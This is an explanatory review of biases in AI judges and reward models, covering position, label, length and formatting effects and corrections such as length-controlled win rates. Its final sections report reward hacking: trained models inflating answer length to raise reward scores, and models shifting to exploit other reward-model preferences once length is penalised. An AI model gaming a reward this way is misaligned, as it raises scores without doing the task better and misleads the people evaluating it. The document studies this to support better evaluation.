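In most pairwise prompts, the first answer is also labelled "A" or "1", so a judge biased towards the first position gives the same verdicts as one biased towards that label. To separate the two biases, a researcher has to vary position and label independently, so that the same answer appears first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B. Swapping the labels while keeping the order fixed then shows whether the judge's preference stays with the position or follows the label. A judge can have both biases, and in the usual layout they may add up or cancel out.

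Early attempts to explain the bias used multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that shuffling the option labels changed the models' bias little, while removing them and asking for the text of the chosen option reduced it notably. This suggested that the labels were the main cause. The bias that remained without labels was irregular, and for some Llama 2 models removing the labels slightly increased the total bias, possibly because two preferences had been offsetting each other.

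*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and found it inconclusive because the effect varied so widely between models. Its own test replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order. The models still favoured some symbols over others, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. Claude-v1 became much more consistent when Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants, which shows that labels can matter in judging too.

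More recent tests find that position matters independently of labels. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) measured the two effects separately in models that evaluate texts. Jev favoured the second position on all three choice tasks, Clef had almost no position preference, and Perplexity's preference changed direction with the task. Label preferences also varied, but the two effects barely interacted, so a developer can measure and correct them separately.

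The form of the reply can even reverse the direction of the bias. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini leaned 15.8 percentage points towards the first-listed option when it restated its verdict freely. It leaned towards the last option by 23.3 points with a yes-or-no question and by 12.9 points with a forced choice. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. The study wasn't about judging, but its results suggest that a model doesn't have one fixed preference for a position.

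PINE deals only with place. If a judge prefers whatever carries the label A, relabelling the answers can still change its verdict.

### Why judges lean in opposite directions

Nearly all these judges use causal attention, yet they favour different positions. In the SummEval tests, Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs on which a judge chose the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position on 794 of 795 such pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 273 of 300, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more evenly split, at 68 of 106. On advertisements, Ai and colleagues found that most judges leaned towards the second version, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 had no clear lean.

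A model's size may affect which position it favours. In Wang and colleagues' RewardBench results, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model favoured the second answer. It was right 36.3% of the time when the better answer came first and 66.2% when it came second. The largest favoured the first answer, scoring 87.2% and 75.7%. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far more capable than any of those models, also favours the second answer, so size can't explain the direction of the bias in general.

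The direction of the bias can also change from pair to pair. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) showed three unnamed models each pair of answers up to 12 times in each order. On one set of answers, the first model was fully consistent on 37% of pairs, leaned towards the first answer on 30% and towards the second on 33%. The model was the same throughout, so something in the answers must have helped to set the direction. Vardasbi and colleagues decline to name a single cause, but mention attention, how text is split into tokens and the prompt format as possible causes.

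The most plausible explanation is that the architecture gives a model information about order, and training determines how the model uses it. In experiments with small networks, Wu and colleagues showed that training data can create a preference for particular positions. This explanation remains conjecture for commercial judges, because outsiders can't alter the models' attention or inspect their training data.

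### Order effects inside a rubric

A pointwise judge can't favour the answer shown first, but it may still have to choose from a list of scores, because many prompts define each score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats such a rubric as a multiple-choice question whose options are the scores.

When the scores are listed in the usual order, from 1 to 5, a judge that often picks the last option may favour the last position or may simply rate the answers a 5. Xu and colleagues separated these two explanations with a balanced permutation. They rotated the list so that it started with each score in turn (12345, 23451 and so on), then did the same with the reversed list. Across the ten orders, every score appears twice in every position. A judge that gives an answer a 4 in all ten orders therefore picks each position twice. Without position bias, each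 position should get 20% of the choices, however good the answers are.

They tested six open judges on four datasets with 2,816 items in total. The table shows the results for SummEval, where the effects were among the largest.

| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
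| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias again depends on the judge. Writing the score descriptions as prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth larger, so the list layout isn't the cause. Simplifying the scale to two options doesn't remove the bias either. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's average bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time.

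Order also matters when one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency. Reordering the criteria changed the scores significantly in 58 of 60 tests. Each judge's average shift was between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and the largest for any criterion was 0.80. Shifts of this size are enough to change the ranking of similar answers.

Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate answers per prompt in two ways, by the average score over the ten balanced orders and by the average of ten scores in the standard order. The two rankings had different top candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias probably explains only part of this, because the top candidate still differed on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. Ties may explain some of the rest. With output randomness off, ten scores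 in one order are nearly always the same whole number, so candidates can easily tie for the top score. Averaging over different orders then separates them.

Averaging over balanced orders improved agreement with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. None of the six judges was a leading commercial model, so the size of the effect in such models is unknown.

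### Lists of candidates

Listwise judging makes the problem harder because the number of possible orders grows factorially. Two candidates have two orders, four have 24 and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating the list, as Shi and colleagues did with sets of three, needs only as many orders as there are candidates, but it leaves neighbours mostly in the same order. In a list of ten, a candidate that starts just ahead of another stays ahead of it in nine of the ten rotations. Adding the reversed rotations, as in the rubric experiment, puts each of the two ahead equally often.

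*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) shows the judge the same candidates in several shuffled orders and combines the results into one score. Low average position bias isn't enough to make such a score trustworthy, because a model could give every position a fair share of the top spots on average and still rank the same items inconsistently. Similarly, in pairwise judging, a balanced first-pick rate doesn't rule out a high flip rate. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) examined this consistency in models that sort recommendations, checking whether their preferences between pairs of items stayed the same when the list was reordered.

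Ranking a list directly may be more accurate than comparing pairs first, but also more sensitive to order. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank the candidates either directly or after comparing every pair. On MT-Bench, the direct ranking agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs and the ranking written after the comparisons on 83.7%. The direct ranking had the most position bias, and the intermediate pairwise comparisons had the least.

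When a model ranks a list, changing one answer can also change its verdict on the others. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers, then replaced one of the three. The models reversed their preference between the other two in 7.1% and 10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first. We would expect this difference from causal attention, because a model processes each answer using the text before it but not the text after it. The experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

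### What pointwise scoring gains and loses

Tripathi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of pairwise and pointwise judging. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, telling it not to change the facts. Pairwise judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases and pointwise judges in about 9%. The researchers combined verdicts from both answer orders, so the pairwise figure isn't a position effect. Putting two answers side by side seems to draw a judge's attention to any difference between them, even an irrelevant one.

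In a second experiment, the researchers wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions that a program could check, and made these faulty answers more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy held steady. This is evidence against the 9% being low only because pointwise judges miss differences between answers and so rarely change their verdicts. The judges were four open models from 2024, so the gap between pairwise and pointwise accuracy may be different now.

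Pairwise judging can also produce cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. The two Llama 3 models did this in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases. Pointwise scores can't produce cycles, because numbers have a fixed order. When the models in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* scored texts instead of choosing between them, letter and number labels moved the scores by at most 1.57 percentage points, much less than changes to the rubric did.

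Pointwise scoring is less able than pairwise judging to separate close candidates. On answers that followed all their instructions equally well, Tripathi and colleagues' pointwise judges gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while their pairwise judges declared ties 2% to 7% of the time. Identical scores were correct there, but Wang, Zhang and Choi also found many ties on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is better. Using whole-number scores from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%.

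When a judge gave two answers the same whole-number score, its probabilities often still favoured one of them. Suppose a judge puts a 60% probability on a score of 7 for both answers, and the other 40% on an 8 for one and a 6 for the other. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. On the tied pairs, these averages favoured the better answer about 70% of the time. Using averages for all pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's pointwise accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. The method needs the probability of each score, which not every provider reveals.

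Even with averages, the better format depends on the judge. GPT-4o reached 88.0% on RewardBench with pointwise scoring and 90.5% with pairwise ranking. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters did better pointwise on the same test, though two of the three did better pairwise on MT-Bench. Wang, Zhang and Choi think comparing two answers requires a stronger model. Pointwise scoring is the safer choice for a small judge, or for criteria that each answer meets or fails by itself. A strong judge choosing between two good answers will usually do better if it sees both, provided the developer runs the comparison in both orders.

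## Do AI judges favour longer answers?

Judges often choose the longer of two answers, but that alone doesn't show a bias, because longer answers are often better. If the longer answer is better in 60% of a benchmark's pairs, a perfect judge will choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The correlation between which answer is longer and which one wins is then 0.20, even though the judge ignores length. A correlation of zero on this benchmark would mean that the judge was either guessing or marking long answers down.

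Researchers have three ways to test for length bias. They can correlate length with verdicts on ordinary answers, which is cheap but mixes bias with merit. They can pad an answer with words that add no content and see whether the judge likes it more. Or they can truncate a complete answer and see whether the judge notices the loss. The last two work best together, because different kinds of judge give different combinations of results:

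| Kind of judge | Padded answer or original? | Complete answer or truncated? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes length, whatever the content | Padded | Complete |
| Judges the content | Tie, or the original | Complete |
| Likes brevity, whatever the content | Original | Truncated |
| Notices neither length nor content | No preference | No preference |

### Padding and truncation tests

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

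Soumik ran a less extreme version on newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178, that was supposed to add no new facts. A judge's score was the share of pairs on which it chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude's score reflects a net difference of only six verdicts, which is weak evidence that it prefers short answers, but it clearly didn't favour long ones as Llama did. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length.

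The same judges compared 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, with versions cut to about 40% of their length. Llama chose the complete answer 88% of the time, GPT-4o 96%, and the other three every time. A simple preference for short answers therefore doesn't explain why Claude and GPT-4o resisted padding. The result is less informative about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that simply preferred longer answers would also pass this test.

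The preference for length also changed with the prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score on the padding test rose from −0.04 to +0.26. With a prompt that also asked for scores on five criteria, GPT-4o's score was +0.28, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.14. For GPT-4o, the reasoning instruction alone produced nearly the whole change, though two of the criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, might also encourage a judge to reward elaboration.

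Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that reasoning helped. They had a model make the worse answer in each pair wordier, then had Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, judge the pairs. Its consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. This result may differ from Soumik's because Jayarao and colleagues used questions with verifiable answers, so a judge that reasoned could discover what was wrong with the wordy answer. Soumik's two answers were meant to have the same content, so there was no such error to find.

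Stronger judges seem less biased towards padded answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed piece of harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax M2 models.

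The newest judges may even be biased against longer answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. The pairs came from CALM, an earlier collection of tests for judge bias. Both answers in a pair were meant to reach the correct result, but one was clearer. CALM pads only the less clear answer, so it can detect a judge that favours padding. A judge that penalises padding will look robust, because the padding gives it another reason to keep choosing the clearer answer.

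Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the clearer answer as well, and found that all five judges were biased against padding. They counted a judge as biased if padding changed clearly more than 5 in 100 of its verdicts, on top of the changes that occurred when it saw the same prompt twice. The instructions told every judge to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, included for comparison, still rewarded padding.

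Marking down padded answers may be fair here, because the better answer's only advantage was its clarity, which padding reduces. The study had no human verdicts on the padded pairs to check this against. But it does show that a test that pads only one answer in each pair can miss how a judge treats padding in the other. Jayarao and colleagues padded only the worse answer, so their figures can't show whether Qwen also marked down good answers for wordiness.

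### A correlation that is too small

*Reliability without Validity* reports far less length bias than the padding tests did. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was positive for all 21 judges, ranging from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers conclude that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023 and no longer needs much emphasis in standard pairwise tests, though they caution that they used only one prompt.

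These numbers are a doubtful measure of length bias, because even an unbiased judge's choices should correlate somewhat with length if the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better. All 21 judges agreed with the human experts on roughly 80% or more of the pairs on which the experts named a winner, so if the experts' choices correlated with length, the judges' choices should have too. The paper gives no correlation for the experts, so it's unclear what correlation to expect from an unbiased judge.

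The correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move each one by about 0.02 in either direction, so even if the true correlations were zero, some of the 21 should have been larger than 0.01. The judges saw the same pairs, so their results are less independent, but it is still odd that every figure is so small.

One possible explanation is that the results from the two answer orders cancelled out. Suppose answer A is longer than answer B, and a judge prefers A in both orders. Its verdict is "first" in one order and "second" in the other. If the analysis always takes the length difference as A minus B but records the verdict by position, one verdict counts as favouring the longer answer and the other as favouring the shorter one. The correlation would then be close to zero for any judge, however biased. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't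 explain how the verdicts were coded or the orders combined. The promised release of the data would let others check it.

Soumik originally confused an answer's position with its length, and correcting this mistake changed the results. One sentence in the published paper still describes all five judges as averse to padding, but the paper's tables contradict this.

All five of Soumik's judges also appear in *Reliability without Validity*, but the results don't match. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padding but a correlation of only 0.0011, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had a slight bias against padding, had a correlation of 0.0035. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest correlation, yet the MiniMax models showed a measurable bias when Yang and colleagues padded the answers. The padding tests are better evidence because they change length deliberately, and they show that the direction of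 the bias depends on the judge.

### Formatting can matter more than length

Longer answers often have more headings, lists and bold text, so a judge that seems to favour length may actually favour formatting. Soumik tested formatting separately, using 50 pairs of answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for such formatting. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. A judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

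Soumik also asked people to choose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs. The table compares the judges' results on these tests with their correlations from *Reliability without Validity*.

| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict | Net preference for the longer answer | Net preference for markdown | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs that people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 | 97% |
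| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 | 53% |
| Human readers | | | | 57% |

Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did. The exception was Llama, although Soumik calls the pattern universal. The contrast was most striking in Claude, which did not favour padded answers but strongly favoured markdown.

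The comparison with people suggests that most of these judges overvalue markdown. It rests on two readers, one of whom was Soumik, and they made the same choice on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Even so, the margin of error on their average was about 13 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. No one ran the same check for length, so we don't know how many people would have chosen the padded answers.

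Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose it for maths questions, where a clear layout can help. For creative writing, Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45.

### Length-controlled win rates

A developer who can't remove a judge's preference for length can try to correct for it afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

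Length strongly affected the win rate. The baseline model's win rate against its own usual answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

To correct for this, they estimated what the win rate would have been if both answers had had the same length. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors. In simplified notation, the probability that the model beats the baseline on a given prompt is

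P(win) = logistic(q + c × tanh(d / s) + k × g).

The logistic function is the one from the Bradley–Terry model, and its input here has three parts:

- **The model term, q,** is the model's general lead over the baseline, apart from length and the particular prompt.
- **The length term, c × tanh(d / s),** depends on d, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence counts for less once an answer is already much longer. The coefficient c measures how strongly the verdicts for this model follow length.
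- **The prompt term, k × g,** allows for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. The difficulty of the prompt is g, and k measures how much it affects this model's chances.

The method first estimates the difficulty of each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard. It then fits q, c and k for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, it sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining probabilities:

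Length-controlled win rate = average over prompts of logistic(q + k × g).

Suppose that a model has q = −0.4 and c = 1, and that its answers to two prompts are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76. If the first prompt is hard for the baseline and the second is easy, the calculation might look like this:

| | Model term | Length term | Prompt term | Win probability | With the length term at zero |
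|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −0.4 | +0.76 | +0.5 | 70% | 52% |
| Prompt 2 | −0.4 | +0.76 | −0.5 | 47% | 29% |
| Average | | | | 58% | 41% |

The model beats the baseline on the ordinary win rate but loses after the correction for length. The corrected figure is still easy to read as a win rate, because the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself and swapping the model and the baseline turns 41% into 59%.

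### What the correction achieved

After the correction, asking a model for longer or shorter answers changed its AlpacaEval score much less. The baseline model's range of scores shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% when asked to be concise and 30.3% when asked for detail. The correction may not have removed all of the judge's bias, or the short answers may have left out something useful.

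The rankings changed too. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell furthest were mostly open models trained on preference data, and they tended to write long answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest that these models had exploited the judge's bias towards long answers.

The new ranking agreed more closely than the old one with Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters could reward a longer answer whenever they found it more useful, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had been giving length more credit than people do. However, the improvement was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.07).

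A developer could also game the method by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except where they are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict that the model would do well at normal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on large values of the length coefficient c, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

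They also tried two simpler corrections. The first averages a model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer with its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. This barely improved the match with Chatbot Arena, and the truncation trick could still raise a model's score by 40.8 points. The second adjusts the win rate directly by the average difference in length. Compared with the regression, it was harder to exploit by truncation, but it matched the Arena's ranking less well and was easier to influence by asking for longer answers.

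### Style control on public leaderboards

Later in 2024, Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for its human votes, called style control. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, describes it as an adaptation of Dubois and colleagues' regression to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that A beats B now depends on their difference in quality plus a term for each difference in style:

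P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …).

Each z is a difference between the two answers in length or in the use of headings, lists or bold text. The weights w show how strongly each feature predicts the votes. The leaderboard then ranks the models by their quality scores alone, as if every answer had the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), this has been the default view of the Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025.

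Controlling for style can change a ranking substantially. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, reports that InternVL and Reka Flash Preview fell sharply under style control. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same correction to Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and found that length had more influence than any formatting feature.

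People's preference for length isn't constant either. *RSI Arena* collected votes in two stages and estimated the weight on length at 0.169 in one and 0.394 in the other. The first estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The Arena's own published figure from 2024 was 0.249. A developer who borrows a weight from another leaderboard could therefore correct too much or too little for length.

### The merit that comes with length

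The main objection to all these corrections is that they can remove credit for merit along with bias, because the regression doesn't identify why longer answers win. In the worked example, the fall from 58% to 41% would be the same whether the judge favoured padding or the extra text covered an important exception. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length.

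*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* gives the objection some support. It divides what makes an answer win into two parts. Desirability includes qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, while information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. In its experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass. If this is right, a length correction removes some of the credit an answer gets for information that a reader might want.

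The correction can also overrate short answers. It credits a terse model with the score it would probably have achieved if its answers were as long as the baseline's, but the model never wrote those longer answers. Users still get the short ones, which may leave out information.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length brought its results closer to Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that the correction removed more bias than real differences in quality. Style control on human votes is harder to defend this way, because those votes are the usual standard for comparison. If people prefer longer answers because they learn more from them, a style-controlled ranking discounts something they value.

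A sensible compromise is to publish rankings both with and without the length correction, as *RSI Arena* does. If a model's position depends heavily on the correction, a developer using an AI judge can test that judge by padding the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others. If the padding doesn't change the judge's choices, it probably preferred the model's long answers for a better reason than their length.

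## What happens when a reward model's length preference is used in training?

When a reward model slightly prefers longer answers, a model trained on its scores may learn to write much longer ones. Adding sentences may raise the score a little on most prompts, and it is easier than reasoning better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes this as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

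### How a small preference grows

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities have changed. With this penalty, the ideal result of training follows a simple formula, where ∝ means "proportional to":

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

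Suppose a model is equally likely to give a short answer or a padded version of it, and the reward model scores the padded version 0.1 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model prefers the padded version 52.5% of the time, a bias that would be hard to notice in a test. But if the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.04, training multiplies the odds of padding by exp(0.1 / 0.04), or about 12, and the model ends up padding 92% of the time. Tripling β reduces this to 70%, but it also limits the improvements the developer wants. These figures assume training reaches the theoretical optimum. Real runs stop short of it, so padding usually increases less.

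Wang and colleagues give a second reason for the growth. Early in training, answers with higher scores tend to be better. Later, the model being trained writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and surface features such as length can dominate the score.

### The first measurements

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward from training came from length. They trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-made preferences. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

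| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the answers more than doubled in length, and the gain almost disappeared when the researchers compared answers of similar length. Length mattered less on Stack, probably because its answers were close to the length limit from the start.

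For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting models about as often as those trained on the real reward model. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain this, because when the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers were longer than under the length rule (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing more.

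The length preference was hard to remove because it made up much of what the reward models had learned. The WebGPT reward model matched human preferences on 61.5% of pairs. Balancing its training data by length reduced this to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

### Length growth in a 2026 experiment

Answers still get longer when newer models are trained. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

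The team compared standard GRPO with a version that rescales each reward by the answer's length. The scores come from two chat benchmarks that use AI judges, and the lengths are average tokens per answer.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard length | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
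| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Standard GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's Arena-Hard answers. The rescaled version scored slightly higher while keeping answers near their original length, so the improvement didn't depend on the extra text. Standard GRPO lowered the smaller model's AlpacaEval score.

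The rescaled reward is the original reward, between 0 and 1, multiplied by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

With the researchers' setting of α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one half as long keeps 86%, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Halving an average-length answer gains about 0.10 points if its reward before the length adjustment is 0.9, but only 0.01 if that reward is 0.1. The usual method, subtracting a fixed penalty per token, gives good and bad answers the same bonus for being short, so a model can raise its score by cutting text without regard to quality. When the researchers tested subtracting a penalty, it lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

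Multiplying doesn't remove this shortcut completely. Because GRPO divides by the spread within each group, length still decides which answers it reinforces when they all have nearly the same original reward. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer earned the maximum, but length can still decide the outcome in a group of equally mediocre answers.

### Some newer reward models mark down long answers

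A reward model can also prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. A language model then rewrote the correct solutions to be more verbose, which raised their average to 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often before and after the rewrite.

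The researchers also tried removing the length preference from inside the reward models. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the whole answer as a list of numbers. They averaged these lists separately for the verbose and concise solutions, and used the difference between the two averages as the "length direction". They then removed the part of each answer's list that lay along this direction and had the model score what remained. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution before and after this change.

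| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before → after | Verbose correct solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Only DeBERTa scored longer solutions higher. When the solutions had similar lengths, its scores did not distinguish correct from wrong ones, so its 83.7% reflected verbosity rather than mathematical ability. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. Even if padding deserves a lower score, a padded correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one.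 The rewriting could also have introduced mistakes, which may explain some of the drop.

Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Yet when Li and colleagues trained with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, answers doubled in length. Both results can be true because the reward model's length preference depends on the task. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) had it score 64 answers to each prompt and correlated the scores with length. The average correlation was 0.13 for general instructions and only 0.02 for maths problems. A developer who tested this reward model only on padded maths solutions would expect training to shorten answers, but training on open-ended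 chat would probably lengthen them.

### Penalising length can change something else

If a reward model favours length, the obvious remedy is to subtract the part of the reward that length explains. Lamparth and colleagues write the standard version as a projection:

new reward = old reward − g × length.

A linear regression on a fixed set of answers estimates the coefficient g, which is how much the reward rises with length when the other measured features stay the same. If g is 0.3 points per 100 tokens, a 200-token answer loses 0.6 points and a 400-token answer loses 1.2. Repeating the regression on the same answers after this subtraction gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

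A length correction always passes a test on the data used to fit it, but it doesn't address the reward model's other preferences. If the model being trained can no longer earn reward by writing more, it may exploit another preference instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

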